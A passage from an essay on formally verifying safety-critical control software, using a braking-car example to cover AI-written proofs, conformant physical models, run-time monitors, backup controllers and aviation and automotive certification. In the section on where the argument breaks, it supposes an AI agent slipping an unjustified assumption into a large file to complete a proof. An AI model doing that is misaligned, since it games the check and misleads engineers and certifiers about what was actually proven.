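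AI can already find concurrency bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that appear only when events happen in a particular order). Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real but point out that such a run does not prove the code correct. Like Specula's clean results, it does not cover what the formal model omitted.

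Rounding is easier to handle. KeYmaera X proofs use exact real numbers, while a processor typically keeps about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format. In one evaluation of the acceleration test, each rounding shifts a distance of 42.8 metres by a few micrometres at most. The team could add a centimetre to the required distance and prove that the total error stays below that. This is simple for a formula that starts afresh in each cycle. But many controllers also keep running totals, such as the accumulated difference between the desired and the actual speed, in which a small error can build up over hours, as it did in the Patriot's clock. The proof then needs an error bound that holds however long the machine runs.

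To prove that the software never crashes, the team can let every sensor reading take any value. The result is stronger than necessary because it also covers broken sensors. A theorem about motion, however, needs assumptions about how accurate the readings are and how each one depends on the previous command, and the binary contains neither.

Researchers have connected all these levels without AI for a small machine. In 2018 Brandon Bohrer and colleagues presented VeriPhy, which starts from a controller model proved safe in KeYmaera X and produces machine code linked to that model by a chain of proofs. It accounts for rounding by replacing exact numbers with ranges that are certain to contain them. The generated program checks each command and substitutes a safe one if necessary. The team tried it on a ground robot. VeriPhy did not have to handle an existing product's code, where AI agents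 have now shown most of their strength.

### Annotated C and code for vehicles

Verifying source code is an older alternative to verifying binaries, and it suits engineers who already write controllers in C. The engineer annotates the code with details such as what a function requires and guarantees, and which invariant each loop maintains. A tool turns these into logical conditions and passes them to a solver.

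Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. Its solver does much of the proof automatically, but users often have to guide it with annotations that require a knowledge of logic few programmers have. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) identifies these annotations as a barrier, and Dafny's developers therefore proposed a tool in which an LLM suggests them. As an example of the older approach, they report that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the program.

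Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes CNnotator, which uses an LLM to annotate C functions that handle memory. The annotations specify which function owns a piece of memory, and so which one may change or release it. The LLM is given a tutorial on the annotation language, writes an annotation and revises it if tests fail. To test an annotation, the tool builds memory states that satisfy it, runs the function on them and checks for errors. The annotation language also supports proofs, but Galois did not use them for CNnotator. The annotations can therefore help a programmer understand old code, but they are not proven to hold every time the code runs.

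Other projects have the LLM write the C program and leave the specification to people. VeCoGen, which Merlijn Sevenhuijsen and colleagues presented in 2024, takes a formal specification, an English description and some test cases, and has an LLM generate programs until a verifier accepts one. It solved 13 of 15 problems from programming competitions. A related Swedish study that year, by Minal Patil and colleagues, used three case studies from the heavy-vehicle industry and found that LLMs could generate formally correct code for them even without verifier feedback. This is the most direct evidence about automotive code, though it concerns small modules written from scratch and specifications that engineers had already formalized.

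In aviation, Wang and colleagues' work on Lockheed Martin's challenge problems comes closest, but the model checker finished for under half of the properties. The closest result for medical devices is Tahat's incubator controller, a textbook example with code generated for the purpose. Ishii's work on Autoware proved a property of a model of the steering law, not of the program that runs in the car. No comparable result has appeared for rail software, even though railway interlockings consist mostly of discrete logic and were among the earliest industrial uses of formal verification.

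These studies are at least hundreds of times smaller than the autumn's proofs, and most used much weaker AI models. A current agent would probably do far better on the same C code. Nobody has reported trying one on a complete flight controller, so it is unknown whether it could finish those proofs.

### The cost of a proof

Lines of proof are a poor measure of progress, partly because reported counts for the same project can differ widely. The summary of the announcement *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a figure of over three million lines, while the paper gives about 6.5 million. Keles credits Claude with a billion lines for a project that OpenNET puts at 180 million lines. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years, but no human team would have written such long proofs.

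Expert time is a more informative measure, and it has fallen sharply. In June 2026 the Lean developers reported that generating proof obligations from code had not scaled in proof assistants. By the end of October, Claude had verified binaries with 18,000 instructions, and a small team had a proof for x86 after six weeks. An earlier Galois post, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, found that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps in Lean but needed an expert as a "project manager" for the whole job. AlphaProof Code's agents searched for proofs autonomously, and people worked on the specification.

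That specification now accounts for a large part of the remaining work. The Signal proofs rely on 26,000 trusted lines, three times the length of seL4's C code. Much of this describes the processor and can be reused, so verifying a second program for the same chip should take less work. For control software, the specification would also have to cover running times, interrupts, the devices attached to the processor, and the control law that the binary has to follow. Somebody would still have to write these additions and check them against the hardware, even with an agent that is very good at proof search.

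A fair test would be affordable at current prices. A team could ask AI agents to prove that the existing binary of a small brake or flight controller, running on a microcontroller with a timer and one interrupt, issues every command on time and in accordance with a control law already verified in KeYmaera X. If the agents succeeded in a few weeks, engineers could review the control law and the list of assumptions instead of the machine code. If the agents failed, the unproved goals would show whether the obstacle was the arithmetic, the interrupt or the timer.

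## Whether the model matches the real machine and its surroundings

Suppose that AI agents pass this test, and the braking car has a proof of its control law, a proof that its binary obeys that law, and a guarantee that every decision comes on time. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 42.8 metres from an obstacle, and the controller lets it accelerate for a tenth of a second before braking. The model assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², but worn brake pads reduce this to 4 m/s².

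After the burst, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s and has 40.8 metres left. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in exactly that distance. At 4 m/s² it needs 20.2²/8, or about 51.0 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). The theorems are still true, because they apply only to cars that brake at 5 m/s².

A model can also leave out something the real machine does. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a car brake whose hydraulic unit takes 0.14 seconds to respond to a command. The model of the braking car has no such delay. If the real car has the same delay, it travels another 2.8 metres before the brakes act, and it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s even if the brakes then slow it at the full 5 m/s². The engineer has to add the delay to the equations,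 which raises the required distance to 45.6 metres, and prove the theorem again.

### From failed assumptions to a risk of harm

If a proof excludes harm whenever its assumptions A hold, harm can occur only when A fails. Therefore

P(harm) ≤ P(A fails).

Here "harm" means a violation of the specification, and A includes everything the proof takes for granted, from the braking rate to the form of the equations. When A consists of several assumptions, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of failing. As an invented example, suppose that in a million emergency stops the brakes are too weak 100 times, the distance reading is wrong 20 times and a decision comes late once. The probability of a collision in an emergency stop is then at most 121 in a million, whether or not these failures are independent. Better brakes would lower this bound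 far more than a faster processor would.

The true risk may be much lower, because weak brakes cause a collision only if the obstacle is also near the limit of the stopping distance. But to claim a lower figure, the engineer would have to know how often that happens, which the proof doesn't cover.

Someone also has to estimate how often the assumptions fail. For very rare failures, this again requires the operating evidence that Butler and Finelli described. By the earlier calculation, supporting a claim that the brakes are too weak in no more than one emergency stop in a million takes about 4.6 million stops with no weak ones. A test rig that performs one stop a minute would need almost nine years to complete them, and almost 9,000 years to support a claim of one in a billion.

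The proof does make the evidence easier to collect. Testers can measure braking on an empty track or a rig instead of waiting for collisions, and they can examine one part of the car at a time. They also measure the deceleration in each stop, which shows how close the brakes come to the limit. If 10,000 stops all produce between 7 and 9 m/s², a rate below 5 m/s² looks unlikely under the same conditions. But to estimate a probability such as one in a million, the engineer has to assume something about the shape of the distribution. Measurements on dry roads with sound brakes also don't show how the car will brake on ice or with a leaking brake line.

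### Ranges and conservative models

The usual remedy for an uncertain number is to replace it with a range. A proof for every braking rate of 4 m/s² or more covers the worn pads and, as calculated earlier, raises the required distance from 42.8 to 53.0 metres. The required distance rises steeply as the range widens. On ice, the car may brake at only 1 m/s², and a proof that covers this requires 206 metres at the same speed, a distance so long that a car keeping it in a city would hardly ever accelerate.

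A designer can reduce this drawback by making the range depend on the conditions, for example by allowing for 1 m/s² only when the air is near freezing. The proof then also assumes that the car recognises icy conditions. Black ice on a bridge when the thermometer shows 5 °C would break this assumption.

Using ranges instead of exact values is one way to make a model conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real machine can do and probably some things it can't. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. A proof that covers every temperature below 50 doesn't need the exact value, but somebody has to establish that the temperature really stays below 50, which for most machines means taking measurements.

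### Fitting a model to measurements

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues start with a model that predicts a single outcome and add uncertain terms to its equations. A program then finds the smallest ranges for these terms that make the model's predictions enclose every recording of the real machine. They call the resulting model reachset-conformant, meaning that at every moment the set of outputs it allows contains the machine's outputs. If this also holds beyond the recordings, and the model's outputs never enter an unsafe region, then the machine's outputs never enter it either.

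The test bench had a real brake disc, pads and hydraulic unit, and represented a front brake of a battery-electric car. In each of eight tests, it braked from the equivalent of 100 km/h at a pressure of 54 bar, and the team recorded 1.5 seconds of data. The tests ranged from cold to hot, and some used a wet or corroded disc. An ordinary model needed different parameters in each test. The parameter for how strongly pressure responds to a command, for example, varied from 2.2 to 4.1. When the team fitted one set of parameters to six tests, the mean squared error for pressure was at least seven times as large as in any individual fit. A single model with ranges enclosed those six recordings and also the other two, which the program had not used.

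How far can an engineer trust such a model in the next test? If that test comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, the expected probability that its recording stays within the model's predictions is at least

1 − p/(n + 1),

where n is the number of tests and p is the number of ranges that the program fits. With six ranges and six tests, this guarantees only 1/7, or about 14%. Lützow and colleagues accept that eight tests can demonstrate the method but that a useful guarantee would take considerably more. With six ranges, the formula requires 599 tests for 99% and about six million for a miss rate of one in a million. All eight tests also used the same disc, pads and pressure command, so repeating them would provide no guarantee for gentle braking or for another supplier's pads.

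A change to the machine can invalidate the ranges. When the team doubled a setting in the pressure controller's software, the pressure rose faster between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the recording than the old model allowed. The program widened the ranges to enclose a recording of the changed brake, but one recording supports hardly any guarantee. Until engineers have recordings, they can widen the ranges only by judgement.

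Separate teams can fit models of individual components and then connect them. The team connected separately fitted models of the hydraulic unit and the friction between pads and disc. The recordings fell within the range the combined model predicted, and the coverage formula still applies if p counts the ranges of both components. Engineers can therefore model a supplier's part before anyone has built the whole brake. The combined model is again more conservative, predicting a wider spread of braking torque than a model the team fitted to the whole brake at once.

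### What carries over from the model

If the model's range of possible outputs contains the real machine's output at every moment, a proof that the model never enters a given region also holds for the machine. This isn't true of every requirement in temporal logic. Suppose a model lets a pendulum hang slightly to the left or slightly to the right, but never change sides. A real pendulum that swings between these two positions stays within the model's range at every moment, but a proof that the pendulum never changes sides holds for the model and not for the real pendulum.

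For such requirements, the model has to reproduce each recording as a whole, which researchers call trace conformance. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) presents ConfID, a tool that can fit ranges for either trace conformance or moment-by-moment conformance. In simulated pendulum experiments, models fitted for moment-by-moment conformance enclosed 99% of new runs but reproduced none of them as a whole. Models fitted for trace conformance reproduced 98%, with ranges of nearly the same size. An engineer with a requirement such as "within half a second" should therefore ask for trace conformance.

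The team also used recordings from a large KUKA industrial robot, each covering only about half a second of motion. After fitting its model to 200 recordings, ConfID reproduced about 98% of new ones, slightly above the 97% that the theory guarantees on average. This is good evidence that the method works on a real machine, but missing one run in 50 is far too often for safety-critical systems. For the pendulum, 500 recordings guarantee 95% coverage, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the recordings were misleading. Raising the guaranteed coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings.

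Robots that touch things need a hybrid model because their motion changes abruptly on contact. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) allows for uncertainty in the moment of contact and in the motion before and after it. Tang and Althoff fitted such models to two real robots and report that the method substantially reduces the testing that industrial applications need.

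Lützow and colleagues warn that ConfID's guarantee does not hold if the operating conditions change. *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (2023) shows the effect of such a change on a wheeled robot. The researchers used a simulator to calculate where the robot could go, and verified that this region contained no obstacles. The real robot stayed inside the region, apart from small deviations. With oil on its wheels, which the simulator did not model, it left the region and hit an obstacle.

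AI has so far played a small part in building these physical models. In one of their brake experiments, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a neural network with 16 hidden neurons to predict its pressure. With fitted ranges, the network's predictions enclosed all eight recordings, but they were less precise than those of the physics-based model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulator fitted to data. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model. Adding three springs to the simulator approximated it well enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has a certified error bound for that approximation.

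None of these experiments used an LLM to write or correct the physical model. The closest case in the studies described earlier is the storm-water pond that Claude modelled in Uppaal, and nobody compared the model with a real pond. An LLM could propose a missing term, such as the 0.14-second delay, and the program would then check whether the model could enclose the same recordings with smaller ranges. As with invariants, the suggestion could come from an unreliable source because an independent test would check it, although the test would only be as good as the recordings.

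### "Pedestrian" and pixels

The braking car's proof also assumes that the controller has the correct distance to the obstacle. In a self-driving car, this distance may come from a neural network that processes camera images. An engineer can write "the distance is never negative" as a formula because distance is a variable in the model. Mavridou and colleagues point out that the requirement "Always detect pedestrians" has no such variable to refer to, because the network's input consists of raw pixels. An image of two million pixels contains six million colour values, and the same person produces very different values in sunlight, in rain or half hidden by a parked van. A formula that identified exactly the images that contain a pedestrian would itself be a perfect detector and would make the network unnecessary.

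Engineers therefore replace the missing formula with an assumption about the network's errors, for example that the reported distance is within one metre of the true one. The controller subtracts a metre from each reading, so when travelling at 20 m/s it accelerates only if the reported distance is at least 43.8 metres. The rest of the proof works as before.

A missed pedestrian is harder to handle because there is no reported distance to correct. The engineer has to assume something like "the network reports every pedestrian within 60 metres at least once every 0.3 seconds". Testers can use labelled recordings to estimate how often this assumption fails, and the estimate enters the bound on harm as it would for any other assumption. They cannot safely calculate it from the error rate for single images. If the network missed a pedestrian in one image out of 100 and the errors were independent,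 it would miss the same person in three consecutive images only once in a million cases. But if it misses someone in one image because they are wearing a dark coat at night, it will probably miss them in the next two as well.

Tools for verifying neural networks can prove a narrower claim, typically that a network gives the same answer for one image that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and for every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a small amount. This covers far more images than anyone could test, but not the same pedestrian two steps to the left, because moving a person changes many pixels by a large amount. The theorem also relies on the human label. Networks whose inputs are a few measured quantities, like the neural controllers discussed earlier, are easier to specify because an engineer can write the requirement in terms of those quantities.

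SemaLens, a design by Mavridou and colleagues, tests vision networks in terms that people understand. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text, to measure how closely an image matches a phrase. A tester can use this measure to check whether a set of test images includes enough fog or darkness, without labelling them by hand. SemaLens would fill any gaps by generating new images from written descriptions. It would also examine whether a network gives the right answer for a plausible reason. If a network classifies an image as a truck, for instance, SemaLens would check whether the network's internal values correspond to concepts such as "metallic" and "rectangular".

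The one worked example of SemaLens uses the NASA rover that must reach a traffic cone. A monitor compares each camera image with captions for "on the path" and "at the cone", treats a similarity above 0.4 as true, and checks the resulting sequence against the temporal formula. In a short series of images, it reported from the third image onwards that the rover had met the requirement. The formula has an exact meaning, but a neural network and a threshold that somebody chose still determine whether the rover counts as being at the cone. If the vision-language model and the rover's own network were trained on similar images, they may make the same mistakes. Mavridou and colleagues present SemaLens as a research idea and acknowledge that vision-language models still struggle with complex spatial relationships.

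### Monitors derived from a proof

Nobody can test every condition in advance, so a machine can also check its assumptions while it runs, as the Shonan participants recommended. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda that builds on their meeting, proposes using testing to set the thresholds for these checks and verification to provide the safety constraints.

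ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives the run-time monitor from the verified model itself. After each cycle, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change from the previous readings to the current ones. While the car is braking, this means that there must be a time t of at most 0.1 seconds for which

new speed = v − 5t and new distance = D − vt + 5t²/2.

ModelPlex turns the conditions for a machine to match its model into arithmetic that a small program, called a monitor, can evaluate, and it proves that the arithmetic is right. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), a theorem guarantees that the machine stays safe as long as it passes these checks. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the monitors check the physical behaviour as well as the controller's decisions.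 They can therefore detect worn brakes, which a monitor of the software alone would miss.

Monitors may detect a mismatch between the model and the real machine too late. In the example at the start of this section, the car brakes for a tenth of a second and slows to 19.8 m/s, while the model predicts 19.7. The monitor can raise the alarm then, with the car 38.8 metres from the obstacle. But at 4 m/s² the car needs 49.0 metres to stop, and the brakes are already fully on, so it crashes even though the alarm correctly signals that the proof no longer applies.

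Imperfect sensors delay the alarm further. If each speed reading can be off by 0.25 m/s, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.5 m/s, and a monitor that never raises false alarms has to tolerate that error. If it compares each reading only with the previous one, it could miss the weak brakes for many cycles, because they cause a difference of just 0.1 m/s per cycle. Even if it compares readings over a longer period, it could need a full second to be certain, during which the car travels 18 metres. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* extends ModelPlex to sensors with errors, but no method can recover information missing from the readings.

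Readings may also arrive late or in the wrong order, especially when the monitor runs on a different computer from the machine. In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues study a drone and a remote model that tracks its condition from incoming data. They represent the radio link as a queue that can release messages in any order, and use model checking to test whether the drone and its model stay synchronized. To make model checking possible, they round continuous measurements to whole numbers, so the result concerns the exchange of messages more than the physics of flight.

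Monitors are most useful for faults that develop slowly. If the proof covers every braking rate down to 4 m/s², the car can report any hard stop that brakes at less than 4.5 m/s² and go to a workshop before the pads wear down further. A brief hard braking test at the start of each journey would serve the same purpose. Sudden faults, such as a patch of ice, come without warning, so only an original proof that covers a wider range of braking rates protects against them.

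*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) points out that a proof that uses symbols instead of fixed numbers for delays and tolerances can yield monitors for new robots without new proofs. It also describes the robot in the earlier VeriPhy test as overly simple because it was slow, moved in a straight line, and let the controller set its speed directly. The 2019 paper applies the method to robots that steer from one point to the next.

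### Backup controllers

A monitor needs a backup to switch to, which the Simplex architecture provides. Its decision module switches from an unverified main controller to a simpler, verified one if the main controller's actions may become unsafe, much as Ammann envisions for ARIA. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a module that also switches back once the machine is safe and stable again, so one bad decision doesn't end the journey. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception, where a different algorithm or kind of sensor is less likely to fail in the same way as the neural network.

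The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. For the braking car, the backup is full braking, and the module can use the acceleration test from the original proof. If it reacts one cycle late, the main controller accelerates for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1. The car is then travelling at 20.4 m/s, 38.8 metres from the obstacle, and needs 41.6 metres to stop, so the car hits it at about 5 m/s even with perfect brakes.

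Designers can calculate in advance the states from which the backup is certain to recover, but this region is small because it has to allow for every situation the machine may meet. Calculating the region during operation can make it larger, because only the actual situation matters, but takes computing time while the machine runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method that does most of the computation in advance and adjusts the region while the vehicle runs. In a 50-millisecond control cycle, the adjustment took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest observed case. A proof of the switching time needs an upper bound on the adjustment time, which an observed maximum does not establish.

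The most demanding physical test of a backup used a modified F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now, for example by returning to level flight. The current state is safe if the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it to a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely. The system mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit, rather than switching abruptly between them.

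The team tested the system in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft always stayed within its acceleration and altitude limits and inside a boundary on the map, even when pilots deliberately tried to break these limits. This is strong evidence that the method works on a fast, complicated machine and that the aircraft model was accurate enough in those conditions. However, 14 tests are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if they all count as independent trials, the results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19%. The tests also used human pilots, although Singletary and colleagues intend the system to supervise AI pilots too.

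The F-16's system and the braking car's decision module both use a model to predict the backup's effect. If the car's worn brake pads also weaken its backup, switching to it earlier helps only if the designers have allowed for the wear. A backup with separate hardware, such as a second braking system, does not rely on those pads but adds cost and weight.

### The objection that nobody can model the world well enough

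In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that these difficulties rule out strong guarantees about the physical world, at least in the near term. Proofs concern symbols, and any model of a real environment is a rough approximation. Even a perfect model would need data about the world's initial state, which is often the hardest part to obtain. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified the design of its landing computer but had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a defective transistor would not disable the computer. Anyone who receives a proof about a machine also has to establish that it applies to the machine they have.

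The braking car supports the last point, because the theorem no longer describes the car once its brake pads wear down. But Dickson's conclusion mainly concerns much more ambitious proofs, such as a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can never produce a dangerous virus. That would require a model of how an unknown virus affects the human body. A model of a brake needs far fewer properties, and engineers can measure them.

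*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model need not be exact. A conservative model can leave most details open and doesn't require complete data about the starting state. The braking car's theorem, for instance, doesn't require the car's exact distance from the obstacle if a lower limit is enough. Monitors and backup controllers provide protection when the model is wrong. Verification is also easier when it covers only a short period ahead, since the main controller may do anything from which the backup can recover over the next few steps.

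In a separate reply to Dickson, Agustin Martinez Suñe objects to describing the framework as a promise that nothing will ever fail. The framework also accepts a limit on the probability of harm. The objection is fair about the framework's aim, but it doesn't make the limit easier to justify.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that conservative models can be both correct and useful, and adds that run-time monitoring would be pointless for anyone who had a real guarantee. The second objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee. The braking car's theorem holds only under certain conditions, which a monitor checks. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) is less critical in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and supports it as part of a portfolio, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

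A conservative model can still be useful for brakes and chemical reactors, because physical laws limit what can happen and a wider margin only requires some extra distance or reduces output somewhat. Conservative models of people are often too restrictive to be useful. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and the model allows them to step into the road at any moment. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can then travel at no more than 10 m/s when it is 10 metres away, and 5 m/s when it is 2.5 metres away. Its permitted speed falls to zero as it reaches the pedestrian, so it can never pass.

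To prove that a car can safely pass a pedestrian, an engineer has to assume something about how the pedestrian will move. Someone who stands three metres from the lane and runs at no more than 3 m/s needs at least a second to reach it, and the proof can rely on that second. A pedestrian at the kerb can enter the lane almost immediately, so the proof has to assume that they will stay where they are, and the bound on harm has to include the probability that they step out.

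## What certifiers would need to accept

Before the braking car goes on sale, somebody has to decide whether its proofs, measurements and monitors make it safe enough. Engineers often set out the reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Suppose the main claim is that the car hits a stationary obstacle in no more than 200 of a million emergency stops. A short version of the case might look like this:

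| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The distance rule is the right requirement and covers the known hazards | Hazard analysis, review by engineers, mutation tests |
| A car that obeys the rule never hits the obstacle, if the assumptions hold | Proof in KeYmaera X |
| The compiled program obeys the rule | Proof about the machine code |
| Every decision comes within 0.1 seconds | Timing analysis for the chosen processor |
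| The brakes and sensors perform as assumed | Rig and track tests, labelled recordings |
| The electronics rarely fail | Failure-rate data, tests with injected faults |
| Owners replace worn pads, and drivers know what the system cannot do | Workshop records, trials with drivers |

Proofs support two of the seven claims. If the proofs are sound, the engineers can allocate all 200 permitted collisions to weak brakes, late decisions and other failures of the assumptions.

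The rows must also be consistent with each other. The rule in the second row must be the same formula as in the third, and the program that the proof covers must be the one installed in the car. Ammann points out that a regulator who receives a proof from a vendor needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Comparing digital fingerprints of the two programs establishes that they are the same, but physical parts such as brakes cannot be checked this way.

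### Which tests a proof can replace

Aviation has detailed rules for using a proof in place of tests. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) counts 71 objectives for Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Together, these objectives are meant to show that the software does what its requirements call for and nothing else.

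Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use formal methods for some of this work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts both documents as one way to meet the airworthiness rules. Applicants must use DO-333 together with DO-178C.

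Under DO-333, a proof can replace tests that the software meets its requirements for normal inputs, and tests that it copes with abnormal ones. Testers normally also measure how much of the code their tests have run, which helps them find gaps in the tests and code that nobody asked for. A proof runs no code, so DO-333 substitutes four other activities:

- Engineers show that a proof covers every requirement, and they justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can return.
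- They show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. The braking car would fail this check if no requirement said what to do when the radar returns no distance.
- They show that each output depends only on the inputs that the design allows. The volume of the radio should not affect the acceleration command.
- They look for code that matches no requirement, such as a forgotten test mode. DO-333 leaves this to human review or other non-formal analysis, because any practical formal tool would miss some cases.

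Airbus has replaced some of its unit tests, which exercise one function at a time, with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes a contract for each C function before the code is produced, and a proof tool then checks the code against the contract. Airbus still tests the assembled software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. Because the proofs concern the C code, engineers also have to show that the compiler preserved the properties they proved. AI-written proofs about compiled programs, like those of autumn 2026, would make this check of the compiler's output unnecessary.

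No proof finds every missing requirement, and Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements, not the code. The best-known later example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In each crash, the flight-control software was doing what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

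### Qualifying the checker instead of the AI

A certifier who accepts a proof relies on the tools that produced it. Tool qualification is the process of showing that a tool deserves this reliance, and another companion to DO-178C, DO-330, sets out how to do it. Cofer explains that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The level depends on what a mistake by the tool could do. For Level A software the levels are:

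| Use of the tool | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| It produces part of the flight software and could insert an error | TQL-1 |
| It checks the software and could miss an error, and its result also justifies skipping other activities | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software and could miss an error | TQL-5 |

TQL-5 is fairly easy to reach, since the user writes down what the tool has to do and shows with test cases that it does it. At the other four levels, the tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software. It is hard to see how an LLM could meet them, because nobody can trace its billions of weights to requirements.

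By Cofer's definition, an LLM that only searches for proofs doesn't need qualification, because the proof checker verifies everything it produces. The checker does need to be qualified. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar position on AI tools in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) states that a tool might not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

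Researchers worked out this approach for conventional tools before LLMs could write proofs. Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, modified Kind 2, a model checker for control software. Most model checkers simply report that a property holds. The modified Kind 2 also returns a number k and a condition φ, and anyone can confirm the result by checking three facts:

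- φ holds for the first k steps of every run.
- If φ has held for k steps in a row, it holds at the next step.
- φ implies the safety property.

With k = 1, φ is an ordinary invariant, like v² ≤ 2bD for the braking car. An SMT solver proves the three facts and outputs proofs that a much simpler program checks, so the result doesn't depend on the model checker or the solver being correct. KeYmaera X, by contrast, accepts its solver's arithmetic without checking it, so a certifier would probably want the solver qualified too, or its answers checked separately.

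Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, examined whether an applicant could qualify the certificate checker instead of the model checker. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the accompanying qualification of Kind 2 as simulated. The exercise gave applicants and authorities a worked example, but no authority had to accept the result for a real aircraft.

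### Where the argument breaks

The argument depends on the checker verifying everything the AI contributed, but the checker cannot verify an LLM's translation of the English requirement into a formula. Engineers can review the formula as they would a junior colleague's work. If they don't, they are relying on an unqualified tool for one of the most error-prone steps.

The same applies to an AI-written model of the plant. DO-333 requires every assumption to be justified, and this covers a figure such as the braking rate b if it is listed. But an agent that adds the assumption "b ≥ 5" deep inside a large file to complete a difficult proof has changed what the theorem means. Proof assistants such as Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and its hypotheses appear in its statement, but a person still has to read both and judge whether they are true of the car.

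Translation between formats is a less obvious weak point. Kind 2 converts its input language into logical formulas before it proves anything, and a mistake there would produce a valid proof about the wrong system. Mebsout and Tinelli therefore ran the same input through the translator of JKind, a tool written by another team in a different programming language. Kind 2 then proved that the two translations always give the same visible results, and produced a certificate for that proof as well. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct translation, since both translators could contain the same error.

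Two LLM translations would be weaker evidence, even if the LLMs came from different companies, because LLMs learn from much of the same text. Several might well replace a company's unusual protocol with the textbook version, as Claude did with Etcd. A translator that follows fixed rules is easier to defend to a certifier.

AI-written flight software raises the same choice. An LLM whose code goes into the aircraft without full verification would need to be qualified at TQL-1. For ordinary code generators, Cofer suggests leaving the generator unqualified and qualifying a tool that verifies its output, at TQL-5. An applicant could do the same with an LLM, but the verifier would have to cover every objective that the applicant no longer meets by other means.

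### Cars and trains

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, reaches a similar result about tools by a different method. Engineers classify a tool by whether a malfunction could introduce or hide an error, and by how likely they are to prevent or detect the malfunction. The tool needs no qualification if they are very likely to do so. An LLM that finds proofs should be exempt if a sound checker verifies them. An LLM that writes specifications should be exempt only if review would catch most of its mistakes.

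But a proof counts for less in a car than in an aircraft. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units only for the two highest of its four risk classes, while it highly recommends requirements-based tests for all four. A manufacturer that wanted to replace those tests with a proof would have to make its own case for doing so. In the United States, carmakers also certify their own vehicles, so the first outsider to examine the proof might be an assessor hired by the company, or a court after an accident.

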